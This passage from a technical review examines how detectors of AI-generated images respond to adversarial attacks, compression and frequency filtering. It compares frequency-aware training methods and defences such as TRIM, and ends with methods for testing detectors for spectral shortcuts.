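Attacks transfer easily between detectors of the same family but much less easily between families. An attack on Ojha's detector barely affected the two convolutional detectors, although all three were trained on the same dataset. Networks of different designs apparently learn different cues from the same images, or at least have different weaknesses.

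The pattern has exceptions. Attacks on the convolutional detectors moderately harmed Koutlis's detector. An attack on Corvi's detector reduced the AUC of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, to 0.08, but an attack on ConvNeXt left Corvi's AUC at 0.89.

Using detectors from different families offers only limited protection. When Eddoubi and colleagues built one attack against six detectors at once, it also fooled the seventh, whichever detector they left out. The highest AUC among the left-out detectors was 0.36, for LaDeDa, which classifies an image from patches of 9 × 9 pixels and had detected no compressed fakes in AIGIBench. The two studies trained LaDeDa on different data, but the contrast suggests that resistance to compression is separate from resistance to attack.

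The released dataset contains attacks on all seven detectors together, so other researchers can use it to test new detectors. The table shows the AUC of five detectors that were not used to make the attacks, again with a limit of 16 levels.

| Detector | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Dual Data Alignment | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 |

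Dual Data Alignment, which trains on pairs matched in their high frequencies, was the best of the five detectors on clean images but the second worst under attack. Matching the pairs is meant to remove accidental cues from the training data, not to resist an attacker. The smaller losses of AIDE, DDD and Effort don't prove that they are robust, because the attacks didn't target them. Eddoubi and colleagues stress that their test can show that a detector is vulnerable but not that it is safe.

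They also tested two commercial detectors on 50 real images and 50 AI-generated ones. Sightengine caught 66 per cent of the unaltered AI-generated images and none of the attacked versions. HIVE caught 60 per cent of the unaltered images and 44 per cent of the attacked versions. Neither detector flagged any of the real images. The sample is too small to give precise rates, but the results show that keeping a detector's workings secret does not by itself protect it.

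### Are these attacks a matter of high frequencies?

A common explanation of adversarial attacks is that they change high frequencies, which networks use and people hardly notice. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of research on adversarial robustness, cites evidence for this view. For example, researchers have found that perturbations able to fool a network on many different images consist mainly of high frequencies. Early defences such as blurring and JPEG compression also seemed to work, as they would if they removed the attack.

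Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that if an attack fails after high frequencies are removed, this shows that those frequencies mattered to the attack, but not that they mattered more than low ones. Comparing the two would also require a test with the low frequencies removed, but this removes most of what identifies the object, so the network would fail with or without an attack. Most of the experiments supporting the claim that high frequencies matter more also used CIFAR-10.

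The group therefore restricted the attack to one frequency at a time instead of filtering the image. They divided the spectrum into 64 frequencies, the same number as in a JPEG block. A frequency matters if an attack confined to it causes many errors. On CIFAR-10, ordinarily trained networks were most vulnerable at high frequencies. On ImageNet and its smaller version, Tiny ImageNet, they were most vulnerable at low to middle frequencies. People could not see the low-frequency changes on these larger datasets either, so an attack can go unnoticed without changing fine detail.

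Maiya and colleagues report similar results when they changed the image size, the network and the kind of attack, and they conclude that the difference comes from the dataset itself. They tested image size because it could also explain the difference, since even the finest detail in CIFAR-10's small images is coarse by the standards of a larger picture. One weakness is that their main method lets some of the change spill from low frequencies into higher ones, so the bands are not completely separate.

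A further experiment suggests that the datasets differ because attacks on low frequencies are more effective against networks that depend more on them. The group trained networks on images with 90 per cent of the lowest band of frequencies removed, then tested them on complete images. Accuracy fell by about 2 per cent on CIFAR-10, 10 per cent on Tiny ImageNet and 35 per cent on ImageNet. The training method also matters, since adversarial training shifted the weak point on CIFAR-10 towards low frequencies.

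Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* that the design of the network also makes a difference. They attacked complete images, then applied a low-pass filter and gradually let higher frequencies back in. With only the lowest frequencies, convolutional networks did about equally well on attacked and unattacked images. As higher frequencies returned, accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose to around 40 per cent and then fell to zero, so most of the harm came from middle and high frequencies.

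Attacks on vision transformers did most of their harm at low and middle frequencies, and accuracy on attacked images was already 10 to 20 points lower at low frequencies. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) had earlier found that convolutional networks were more sensitive than transformers to high-frequency attacks. Adding convolutional layers in front of a transformer made it more sensitive to these attacks.

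For convolutional networks on Tiny ImageNet, Maiya and colleagues found the greatest weakness at low to middle frequencies, while Chen, Yang and colleagues found it at middle to high frequencies. Part of the disagreement may come from what they measured. Maiya and colleagues asked which single bands an attack could succeed in, while Chen, Yang and colleagues asked which parts of an unrestricted attack did the harm. An attack may use high frequencies because they are convenient, even if low ones would also have worked. The groups also divided the spectrum differently, so their "middle" bands may not match.

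### What a filter leaves open

Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest that filtering out middle and high frequencies can make convolutional networks less vulnerable. In their tests, however, even the best filter left accuracy on attacked images at about 40 per cent, and those attacks were not designed to evade a filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could change only the frequencies it keeps. The results from ImageNet and from transformers also show that removing high frequencies does not stop every attack.

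These frequency experiments all used object-recognition networks. The closest evidence on detectors comes from Eddoubi and colleagues, who processed attacked images before testing them. The table shows the percentage drop in AUC from clean, unprocessed images. The attacks were limited to 16 levels and targeted the other six detectors. The shrinking test reduced images from 256 to 64 pixels wide, then enlarged them again.

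| Detector | No processing | JPEG 75 | Shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaDeDa | 54.7 | 55.6 | 3.2 |
| Ojha (CLIP) | 86.5 | 45.2 | 13.0 |
| Koutlis (CLIP) | 94.3 | 67.2 | 52.5 |
| Wang (convolutional) | 73.5 | 72.8 | 27.4 |
| Corvi (convolutional) | 87.0 | 83.2 | 60.9 |

Shrinking the images removes every frequency above a quarter of the original Nyquist limit. It almost restored LaDeDa's performance, so most of the harm to that detector came from fine detail. Corvi's detector still lost 61 per cent. JPEG compression helped the CLIP detectors, which use transformers, but did little for the convolutional ones. If JPEG simply removed high frequencies and convolutional networks were weakest there, we would expect the reverse. Changes of up to 16 levels may be strong enough to survive JPEG's rounding even in fine detail. The processing itself may also have harmed some detectors, but the comparison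 includes no clean images processed the same way to test this.

That direct harm makes filtering a worse trade-off for detectors of synthetic media than for object classifiers. A classifier can still recognise a slightly blurred cat, but the filter may remove the detail that identifies a generator. In the test by Yan and colleagues, a one-pixel blur lowered PatchCraft's accuracy by 13 points and LNP's by 16, with no attacker involved.

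## Does frequency-aware training make detectors more robust?

Frequency-aware training means training that controls which frequencies a detector sees or relies on. Developers can remove a fragile cue from the training images, vary it so that it no longer predicts the label, make it equally strong in real and fake images, or train the detector to rely on evidence that survives processing better. These approaches solve different problems, so a method that helps a detector recognise images from new generators may do little for compressed files, and a detector that handles both may still fail under deliberate attack.

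### Removing the cue

The simplest remedy is to filter out high frequencies before an image reaches the detector. Liu and colleagues tried this with celebrity photographs and synthetic faces, all 128 pixels wide. They trained four convolutional networks to tell photographs from ProGAN faces, then tested the networks on new ProGAN fakes, on fakes from another generator, StyleGAN, and on ProGAN fakes altered by compression, noise or an adversarial perturbation. The networks recognised unaltered ProGAN fakes with high accuracy but did poorly on the rest.

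The researchers repeated the experiment with low-pass filtered images, lowering the cutoff in steps. Accuracy on unaltered ProGAN fakes fell because the filter removed useful information. But ResNet-18 and Xception became considerably more accurate on StyleGAN fakes and altered fakes. The paper mentions no such gain for the other two networks, DenseNet and EfficientNet.

Liu and colleagues conclude that detectors have a frequency bias, meaning that they overfit the frequency differences between the real and fake images in their training set and then fail on fakes with a different spectrum. The StyleGAN result is the best support for this. The results on noisy and attacked images are weaker support because the filter also removes much of the noise or perturbation from the test images, so a detector could improve without having learned a better rule.

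Random frequency masking is a milder way to remove a cue. *Frequency Masking for Universal Deepfake Detection* (2024) proposed it for detectors, and *Towards Sustainable Universal Deepfake Detection with Frequency-Domain Masking* (Doloriel, Ullah and colleagues, 2025) tested it more widely. The method converts each training image into the strengths of its component frequencies, sets a random subset to zero and converts the result back into an image. The missing frequencies change each time, so a rule that depends on only a few of them often fails during training. After training, the detector receives complete images.

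Doloriel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ProGAN images and tested it on 19 sets of images from GANs, diffusion models and other image-processing networks. The table gives the detector's mean average precision in per cent, which measures how well it ranked fakes above real images.

| Share of frequencies masked | None | 15% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 85.1 | 88.1 | 87.2 | 85.3 | 83.9 |

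Light masking helped, but masking 70 per cent of the frequencies was worse than masking none. The gains from masking 15 per cent were uneven. Average precision rose from 62 to 80 per cent on images from DALL-E mini, a small image generator, but fell from 77 to 73 per cent on images from another generator, Guided Diffusion. The test images were unaltered, so these results measure robustness to new generators, not to compression or attack.

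The researchers also masked one band at a time. Masking the "low" band gave 87.1 per cent and masking the "high" band 83.6, from which they infer that a detector needs to see fine detail in training. Their definition of the bands undermines this comparison. They number the frequencies in each direction from 0 to N − 1, and call the first quarter low and the last quarter high. But the numbering wraps round, so in a row of N pixels, frequency N − 1 is the same wave as frequency 1 running the other way, just as a wave of three cycles matched a wave of one cycle in the four-pixel row.

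If the code follows the published definition, the two settings masked almost the same waves, so the gap between their results must have another cause. It might be the average brightness, which only the "low" band includes, or chance differences between training runs. Either way, the comparison provides little evidence about the value of fine detail.

### When do detectors learn fine detail?

Liu and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence for frequency bias. They trained a small convolutional detector on photographs and ProGAN faces and tested it after every epoch (one pass through the training data). The detector got better at recognising StyleGAN fakes and altered ProGAN fakes for about six epochs, then got markedly worse at both.

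The researchers attribute the decline to networks' tendency to learn low frequencies before fine detail. If that were right, developers could protect a detector simply by stopping its training early.

The explanation is open to doubt. Spectral bias is not about the frequencies of an image, and in the experiment by Shunxin Wang and colleagues, ResNet-18 learned the highest band first when that was the easiest cue. Overfitting of any kind would also produce a rise and then a fall. To link the decline to fine detail, the researchers would have had to remove the high frequencies at each epoch and check whether the detector's dependence on them had grown.

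Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), by contrast, argue in *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* that shortcuts, including differences in frequency, take hold at the very start of training. When they adapted a large pretrained network to detection, its training loss fell to about 0.2 within roughly 100 steps. Adding a little random noise to the network's internal features kept the loss near 0.3 over the same period. Their full method, PiND, learns what noise to add and improved average accuracy by up to 8 percentage points over existing detectors.

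A rapid fall in the loss shows that the network found an easy cue, but not that the cue was a shortcut or that it lay in the high frequencies. The two accounts of the timing could both be correct, since one network was small and the other had already learned general visual features. Early stopping is therefore not a reliable remedy, as a pretrained network might learn the shortcut in the first few minutes of training.

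### Varying the cue

In data augmentation, developers randomly compress, blur or add noise to both real and fake training images without changing their labels. This damages the spectral cue in some images and leaves it in others. A cue that often disappears helps the detector less, so training favours cues that survive. Augmentation also makes file format less predictive of the label, although a second round of compression leaves its own traces.

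Augmentation is the standard way to make detectors robust to ordinary processing, and it works well when the training included similar processing. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained without augmentation caught 46 per cent of compressed fakes and 61 per cent of noisy ones. With augmentation, it caught 90 and 94 per cent. But the augmentation included compression and noise, so the test resembled the training.

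Blurring and compressing training images can make a detector less sensitive to faint traces. Doloriel and colleagues compared two versions of CNNDetection, an early convolutional detector. In one, each training image had a 10 per cent chance of being blurred and a 10 per cent chance of being compressed. In the other, both chances were 50 per cent. On unaltered images from a latent diffusion model, the lightly augmented version had an average precision of about 78 per cent and the heavily augmented one about 66 per cent. On CycleGAN images the heavily augmented version did better, with 97 per cent against 90. Heavy augmentation probably taught the detector to ignore a faint trace that would have helped with diffusion images, while the traces of some GANs were strong enough to survive the blurring and compression.

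In adversarial training, an algorithm alters each training image in the way that most increases the detector's error, and the detector learns from the altered images. This is the most widely used defence for object classifiers, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* that it mostly fails for detectors of synthetic images.

Three forms of adversarial training were applied to four detectors on two datasets, giving 24 combinations. The undefended detectors were 92 to 100 per cent accurate on unaltered images. After adversarial training, accuracy on these images was below 70 per cent in 22 combinations, and within two points of guessing in 14 of those. Both exceptions were UnivFD, the CLIP-based detector, on ProGAN images. Its accuracy on unaltered images stayed above 95 per cent, but a standard white-box attack still reduced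 its accuracy to almost zero.

The collapse seems to come from the task, not the network. Zhang and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 the same kind of training on photographs of dogs and cats, and it learned to tell them apart. But with synthetic images, its internal features carried almost no information about the label at any point in training. The researchers attribute this to the features of clean and attacked images becoming entangled.

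The definitions by Ilyas and colleagues suggest a simpler reason. A trace that changes pixels by only one or two brightness levels is useful on unaltered images, but an opponent who can change every pixel by more than that can reverse it. Training against the worst allowed change then gives the detector no reason to use the trace. The same opponent can't erase a cat's shape, which is far too large a feature. If the best evidence that an image is synthetic is very faint, training that rules it out may leave the detector little to learn.

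Even if so, some forms of adversarial training could still work. In their paper on noise, Li and colleagues report that a method called OMAT improves both robustness and generalisation by adding adversarial images to the training set. The video detector SpInShield avoids the collapse by training against changes in temporal frequencies rather than arbitrary pixel changes.

### Making the cue equal in real and fake images

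A detector cannot use spectral differences to tell real images from fakes if both have the same spectrum. In aligned training pairs, the spectra match because each fake is derived from a photograph. For fakes that have no matching photograph, Liu and colleagues developed frequency alignment, which adjusts a finished fake so that the strengths of its frequencies match those of real photographs, while the picture looks nearly the same. This adjustment can also make fakes harder for existing detectors to recognise.

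The researchers tried alignment as a defence in three ways. In the first, they aligned a random half of the training samples. In the second, they aligned every training and test image. In the third, they combined alignment with an augmentation that takes the pattern alignment removed from a fake and adds random amounts of it to both real and fake training images, so that the pattern no longer predicts the label.

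The table shows the percentage of fakes that ResNet-18 caught after training on ProGAN images. The last column is for an adversarial attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels.

| Training | StyleGAN fakes | Compressed | Blurred | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.31 | 45.85 | 45.35 | 0.00 |
| Augmentation | 59.21 | 90.11 | 76.79 | 49.91 |
| Half of training samples aligned | 61.41 | 74.70 | 70.46 | 60.93 |
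| All images aligned | 81.13 | 87.27 | 86.71 | 84.99 |
| All images aligned, with special augmentation | 83.20 | 90.89 | 88.03 | 85.64 |

Alignment raised detection of fakes from the unfamiliar generator from 12.31 to 83.20 per cent, 24 points higher than plain augmentation did. It also raised detection of compressed fakes from 45.85 to 90.89 per cent, but plain augmentation did almost as well. Xception showed the same pattern: alignment raised detection of StyleGAN fakes from 32 to 87 per cent, but was only half a point better than augmentation on compressed fakes.

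Aligning half of the training samples was hardly better than augmentation on StyleGAN fakes and much worse on compressed ones. The large gains appeared only when the alignment step also processed the test images. So the main benefit seems to come from standardising each image before detection, which adds a processing step for every image checked.

### How far do these results reach?

Liu and colleagues report accuracy only on fakes, so the false-positive rate is unknown. The full method scored 100 per cent on unaltered fakes from the generator it was trained on, but a detector that flagged every image would score the same. There is no sign that the method did this. The missing rate matters because FreqNet tended to flag real images in AIGIBench. It matters more here because the defence also applies its alignment step, which was designed to correct fakes, to real photographs.

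The images are also a narrow sample. All are centred faces 128 pixels wide, and both generators are early GANs trained on the same collection of celebrity photographs. The experiment includes no diffusion models or latent decoders. Maiya and colleagues found that the frequencies that matter for adversarial attacks differ between datasets of small and large images, so a result about the highest frequencies at 128 pixels may not hold for images of several megapixels.

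The figures for attacked images need the most caution. The researchers computed the adversarial perturbations on an undefended ResNet, then tested the defended detectors on the resulting images. This measures whether an attack on one network transfers to another, and a transferred attack is much easier to withstand than one computed on the defended detector itself.

Liu and colleagues also tested the defended detectors on fakes altered by their own alignment method, and the detectors caught 94 to 99 per cent. They call this a white-box setting because the defender knows the alteration. That knowledge gives the defender an advantage. They did not test an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence.

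Only the result about generalisation holds up. On these faces, reducing the difference in spectra helped detectors recognise fakes from a second GAN more than ordinary augmentation did. Detectors can achieve the gain under compression without frequency alignment, and the gain in adversarial robustness has not been tested against a strong attack.

### Looking for steadier evidence

Some developers leave the training images unchanged and choose features they expect to survive processing. One candidate is phase, the position of each wave's stripes. *Detecting Compressed AI-Generated Images via Phase Spectrum Robustness* builds on the observation that phase stays stable under compression. It describes a transformer that combines phase with ordinary image features and can learn without matched pairs of original and compressed images.

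The way JPEG rounds values suggests a limit to this stability. Rounding barely changes a strong wave but reduces a weak one to zero, which leaves it with no phase. The phases that survive compression therefore belong mostly to the stronger, broader structure of the picture. In the comparison by Cunha and colleagues, a network given only phases held up slightly worse on degraded images than one given the ordinary colour image. Phase may help as an additional input, but that result gives little reason to rely on it alone.

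Another approach is to learn what the spectra of real photographs look like and treat departures from them as suspicious. These spectra change only as cameras do, while new generators appear every month. *Any-Resolution AI-Generated Image Detection by Spectral Learning* (Karageorgiou, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a detector called SPAI. The detector starts with a transformer trained only on real images, from which either the low or the high frequencies were removed, to fill in what was missing.

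To examine a new picture, SPAI gives this transformer the whole image, its low-frequency part and its high-frequency part. It then compares the resulting features a and b for each pair of versions using

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when the two sets of features point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. The transformer should be better at inferring the missing frequencies of a photograph than those of a synthetic image, so the features should agree more closely for photographs. SPAI records the average similarity and its spread for three comparisons at each of 12 layers, 72 numbers in all. A classifier combines them with a summary of the picture's content.

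SPAI also divides large pictures into pieces 224 pixels wide and learns how much weight to give each piece. This keeps the finest detail, which shrinking the pictures would discard, but computing time grows with the size of the picture. Across 13 generators, SPAI's AUC was 5.5 points higher than that of the best earlier detector.

Only SPAI's first stage learns from real images alone. The final classifier needs labelled fakes, and Karageorgiou and colleagues trained it on Corvi and colleagues' collection, in which the synthetic images are 256 pixels wide. Rajan and colleagues found that an earlier detector trained on that collection had learned a shortcut based on image size. SPAI's training includes random resizing and compression, which should weaken such cues. Even so, Ricker and colleagues found that JPEG compression shifted SPAI's scores strongly towards "real", so the detector's features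 are less stable than the method's premise suggests.

A third source of evidence is detectors built on large pretrained networks such as CLIP and DINOv3. If a developer trains only a simple classifier on top of one of these networks, the detector has less opportunity to adapt to one generator's trace or one collection's file format.

Liu and colleagues tested detectors from several of these families on the same ProGAN fakes, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows the percentage of fakes each detector missed. The attack is again the one computed on an undefended ResNet, with a limit of 8 levels.

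| Detector | Unaltered | Compressed | Noisy | Blurred | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 0.1 | 54.2 | 39.2 | 54.7 | 100 |
| Augmentation | 0.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 11.4 | 68.8 |
| Frequency perturbations in training | 1.6 | 16.4 | 10.5 | 4.3 | 35.0 |
| Pixels and phase | 0.1 | 33.9 | 29.6 | 35.2 | 50.1 |
| Reconstruction learned from real images | 0.0 | 10.7 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 29.6 |
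| Pretrained CLIP features | 0.0 | 30.2 | 15.3 | 18.2 | 27.1 |

No family was best at everything. Augmentation protected best against compression and noise but missed most of the attacked fakes. CLIP features withstood the transferred attack best, but the detector that used them missed nearly a third of compressed fakes. Adding phase helped, though less than most of the alternatives. These figures again leave out false positives. Also, a detector that withstands an attack made for another network may still fail against one made for it. When Eddoubi and colleagues attacked individual detectors directly, they found that the detectors generally lacked robustness.

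### The cost of ignoring high frequencies

Any method that makes a detector rely less on fine detail may make it less likely to fail after compression, but may also make it miss uncompressed fakes. This is because fine detail contains both file-format artifacts and some of the best evidence that a generator made the picture. The low-pass experiment by Liu and colleagues showed that removing fine detail can make a detector miss fakes from familiar generators.

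Li and colleagues, who found the small rise at the end of the spectrum, tried to avoid the dilemma by using fine detail only during training. Their method, STAL, pairs the detector with a helper network that analyses the spectrum of each training image, emphasising the top 30 per cent of the frequency range. The detector processes the image itself and learns to produce features that agree with the helper's. The helper's influence falls to zero before the halfway point of training, and the finished detector runs without it.

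The table shows balanced accuracy averaged over nine test collections. All three versions use DINOv3 and the training pairs of Dual Data Alignment.

| Use of the spectrum | Balanced accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 94.2 |
| In training and in the finished detector | 96.0 |
| In training only | 97.0 |

Most of the gain depended on the highest frequencies. Without the part of the helper that measures the rise, accuracy was 94.4 per cent, hardly better than with no helper. The finished detector was fairly robust. On GenImage, its accuracy fell by 2.4 points when JPEG quality went from 100 to 60, by 1.4 points when the images were halved in size, and by at most 3.1 points under blurring.

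It is unclear what the detector learned from the helper. Dual Data Alignment copies the photograph's high frequencies into the synthetic image, so the detector's training images probably contain little of the rise that the helper measures. The detector may instead have learned lower-frequency traces that tend to accompany the rise. That would fit its resistance to compression, but Li and colleagues did not test this explanation by removing frequency bands from the trained detector's input.

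The choice of pretrained network mattered more than the helper. Replacing DINOv2 with the larger and newer DINOv3 raised accuracy from 90.0 to 94.2 per cent without any spectral guidance. The helper added 2.8 points with DINOv3 and only 1.2 with DINOv2.

Another approach is to keep the detail and account for compression explicitly. The detector in *No Pixel Left Behind* (Mu et al., 2026) does this for large images, using a component that estimates JPEG quality to help separate a generator's traces from those of compression. It raised accuracy by more than 13 per cent on the Chameleon test set and by 8 per cent on a new collection of about 50,000 images of up to 64 megapixels. This can only help while the detail is still in the file, because estimating JPEG quality cannot recover traces lost when a website shrinks a picture.

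The most useful frequencies may also differ between images. Shen, Xuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling Deepfakes* that detectors with a fixed set of low frequencies miss evidence in the middle and high bands. Their detector for manipulated faces divides the spectrum into 64 frequencies, as JPEG does. For each image, it selects the eight that seem most informative and then the next eight, and analyses each group separately alongside the original image. But the detector learns from the training labels which frequencies to treat as informative, so its selection could favour a shortcut if file format predicts those labels.

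A developer who can identify shortcuts without reference to frequency partly avoids the dilemma. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) noted in *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* that a detector's features form separate clusters for different forgery methods. They trained a linear classifier to predict which method produced each fake, then found which directions in the feature space it used. A detector restricted to those directions did well on the kind of forgery in its training data but far worse on other kinds. They then reduced the influence of those directions, either during training or by damping certain neurons in a finished detector.

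This method does not assume which frequency band holds the shortcut, so it could preserve a high-frequency trace that many generators share. However, if all the fakes in a training set differ from the photographs in the same way, for example because none of them has been JPEG-compressed, that difference does not help the classifier tell forgery methods apart. The classifier would therefore miss it, and the shortcut would remain.

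### Defences against an attacker who knows about them

An improvement on compressed images or new generators doesn't predict how a method will perform against an attacker who studies the defence. Few of these methods have been tested against such an attacker. SpInShield has, and it did poorly. For still images, Zhang and colleagues tested TRIM, their alternative to adversarial training, which adds two checks to an existing detector without retraining it.

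One check looks for abnormal confidence. If p is the probability that the detector assigns to "fake", the entropy

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

is close to zero when the detector is sure and highest when p is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues noticed that successful white-box attacks tended to leave the detector unusually sure of its wrong answer, while black-box attacks left it unusually unsure. TRIM therefore sets a normal range for H. If an image falls outside the range, TRIM assumes that an attack has succeeded and reverses the detector's answer.

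The other check compares the detector's output before and after random blurring, cropping and flipping. Blurring weakens the high-frequency part of a perturbation, and cropping and flipping disrupt its pattern. If the output changes a lot, TRIM again reverses the original answer. TRIM therefore uses low-pass filtering to detect an attack and does not take its final answer from the filtered image.

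The researchers then tried two attacks designed to keep the entropy within its normal range. The table shows accuracy on the attacked images, averaged over both attacks.

| Detector | ProGAN, undefended | ProGAN, TRIM | GenImage, undefended | GenImage, TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNDetection | 0.5 | 91.5 | 5.7 | 77.2 |
| UnivFD | 15.9 | 87.5 | 4.4 | 57.8 |
| FreqNet | 3.6 | 72.1 | 0.1 | 78.8 |
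| NPR | 1.7 | 90.3 | 0.2 | 87.7 |

The entropy check alone gave only 14 to 37 per cent, so most of the protection came from comparing outputs before and after processing. The attacks were adapted to the entropy check but not to that comparison, and an attacker who prepared for both might do much better. Random processing can also make an attack harder to compute without removing the underlying weakness, the objection Haohan Wang raised against filtering as a defence.

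TRIM lowers accuracy even on pictures that nobody has attacked, because it reverses some correct answers. On unaltered GenImage pictures, CNNDetection's accuracy fell from 95.5 to 89.6 per cent and FreqNet's from 95.8 to 85.7. A platform would face this loss routinely, because most pictures it checks will not have been attacked.

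## How should a detector be tested for spectral shortcuts?

A detector may fail on compressed images because it learned an accidental feature of its training files, because it relies on a real but fragile trace, or because its weights have a weakness that has little to do with frequency. No single test separates these explanations, but an evaluator can rule them out one at a time. The first step is to check the files and the data split, because a fault in either would distort every later result.

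### Make the files and the sampling identical

Every real and synthetic test file should have the same size and format, saved by the same software at the same quality. For video, the frame rate should match too. Harraq and Aldwairi added a useful check in their study of heartbeat detectors. After re-encoding their videos, they confirmed that no metadata field still separated real from fake.

An evaluator who skips this step may not notice a problem at first. When Zhou and Wang saved all their images at JPEG quality 95, the AUCs of the detection scores they audited changed by only about 0.01. The mismatch mattered once they compressed the images further, which is when an evaluator would draw conclusions about robustness.

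If a detector still works on matched files, it is not relying on the final save to identify the label. It might be relying on an earlier save, since re-encoding does not erase every trace of previous compression.

The choice of clips can also reveal the label. Harraq and Aldwairi normally used the first 160 frames of every video. When they took real FaceForensics++ clips from the whole length of each video but fake clips only from the start, the AUC rose from 0.694 to 0.901. A control with the same amount of training data showed that this mismatch caused the rise.

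The evaluator should also resize or crop every image the same way before detection. One score in Zhou and Wang's audit had an AUC of 0.911 on BigGAN images when they were resized and 0.528 when they kept their original size. On Midjourney images, keeping the original size raised the AUC from 0.834 to 0.989.

### Keep people and source footage apart

A detector may recognise people or videos in the test that it has seen in training. The official test list of Celeb-DF++ allows this, because every fake on it shows someone who also appears in the training data, and 85 per cent of the talking-face fakes come from a real video in the training set.

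Overlap between training and test data can bias a score in either direction. When Harraq and Aldwairi removed training fakes that showed the same pair of people as a test fake, a CLIP detector's AUC was 0.759. When they removed the same number of fakes at random, it was 0.819, so this overlap had inflated the score. But removing the real training videos used to make the test fakes raised the AUC slightly, by 0.012 for CLIP and 0.040 for another network. A detector that has learned to call a video real is presumably more likely to accept a fake made from it.

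A leak between training and test data raises the scores of weak detectors most. Testing only on people absent from the training data lowered the AUC of the combined pulse and lip features by about 0.3, but lowered CLIP's only from 0.994 to 0.947. If a company keeps its training data secret, an evaluator can reduce the risk of a leak by testing on material recorded after the detector's release.

The evaluator should set the threshold on separate, unaltered items before altering any test item, and then keep it fixed. Choosing a new threshold for each condition would hide failures that would occur in deployment.

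### Remove a band, then remove others of the same width

An evaluator can test whether a detector depends on a suspect range of frequencies by removing that band and comparing the loss in performance with the loss from removing other bands of equal width. The comparison is needed because almost any deletion does some damage. In the heartbeat study, it showed that most of the detectors did not depend especially on the pulse.

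Comparing deletions of equally wide frequency bands may not be fair for images. Photographs have far more power at low frequencies, so deleting a low band changes the picture much more than deleting an equally wide high one. An evaluator can record how much power each deletion removes and add a control deletion that removes the same amount.

A detector that fails after filtering may be reacting to an input unlike anything in its training data, rather than to the loss of its evidence. Harraq and Aldwairi's experiments provide a clear example. Their detectors classify a trace of how colour changes over time, with frequencies up to 12.5 Hz. The table shows the results after they filtered the traces of talking-face fakes and kept the original threshold.

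| Removed from fakes | Fakes called real (per cent) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 0.998 |
| 4–12 Hz | 1.6 | 0.999 |
| 12–12.5 Hz | 75 | 0.825 |
| Everything above 8 Hz | 97 | 0.589 |
| Everything above 4 Hz | 85 | 0.877 |

Filtering out everything above 4 Hz removes more evidence than filtering out everything above 8 Hz, but it fooled the detectors less often. The 4 Hz filter made the fakes smoother than real traces (an average frame-to-frame change of 0.253, compared with 0.426), and the detectors flagged this as abnormal. Here the unfamiliar input pushed scores towards "fake", but in another detector it could push them towards "real" and make the filter seem to remove more evidence than it did.

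Filtering real items in the same way helps separate the two effects, because real items have no generator trace to lose. Testers can also fill the band with content typical of real items instead of leaving it empty, so that the altered item looks more like the detector's training data. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they gave reconstructions the high frequencies of the original photographs.

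### Retraining answers another question

Some researchers also filter the training data and train a new detector on it. This avoids testing a detector on unfamiliar input, but it tests whether the remaining frequencies contain enough information for some detector to learn from. Filtering only at test time tests which frequencies the existing detector uses.

The two experiments can give opposite results. A classifier trained on only the 4–12 Hz part of the colour traces reached an AUC of 0.992, so that band holds nearly all the information needed. But detectors trained on complete traces performed just as well without that band (second row of the table), because they relied on the alternation just above 12 Hz.

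Together, the experiments can divide a loss into parts. Retraining the heartbeat detectors on heavily compressed videos recovered about half of the AUC they had lost to compression. The evidence needed to recover that half had therefore survived compression, but the original detectors could not use it. Compression may have destroyed the evidence needed to recover the other half, though a better classifier might have recovered more of the loss.

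### Add the suspect band to real items

If a band is enough to make the detector classify an item as fake, adding it to real items should cause false alarms. The evaluator adds the band at the strength typical of fakes and, as a control, adds other patterns of comparable strength.

When Harraq and Aldwairi raised the 12–12.5 Hz band of real traces to the level found in fakes, the detectors flagged almost all of them. When they raised the 4–12 Hz band to its level in fakes, the detectors reclassified only 1 per cent of the real traces as fake. The detectors were therefore reacting to the narrow band and not to added noise in general.

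Lost evidence cannot explain a false alarm on a real item, but an unfamiliar input could, so the control is still needed. A negative result is weaker evidence, since a detector may respond to a particular pattern but not to random noise of the same strength. Yin and colleagues found that training on fog-like noise made a network perform worse in fog, which shows how different two such disturbances can be.

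A positive result does not prove that the cue is a shortcut. Adding a genuine generator trace to a photograph would also cause a false alarm, even though that trace is valid evidence in other cases. Whether the cue is a shortcut depends on whether cameras, codecs or editing software put the same frequencies into real material.

### Map the frequencies nobody suspected

Removing and adding a frequency band only tests for a shortcut the evaluator already suspects. A Fourier heat map, made by adding one wave at a time and recording the errors, can reveal shortcuts the evaluator didn't suspect. The evaluator should make separate maps for real and synthetic items, because a wave that makes fakes look real has different consequences from one that makes photographs look fake.

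Testing each wave at only one strength is not enough. Zhou and Wang audited a score that measures how much a network's description of an image changes when random noise is added, on the assumption that the description changes less for real images. The table shows the AUC for three noise levels, given as standard deviations on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Images | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
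| All seven generators | 0.793 | 0.691 | 0.361 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.534 | 0.405 | 0.149 |

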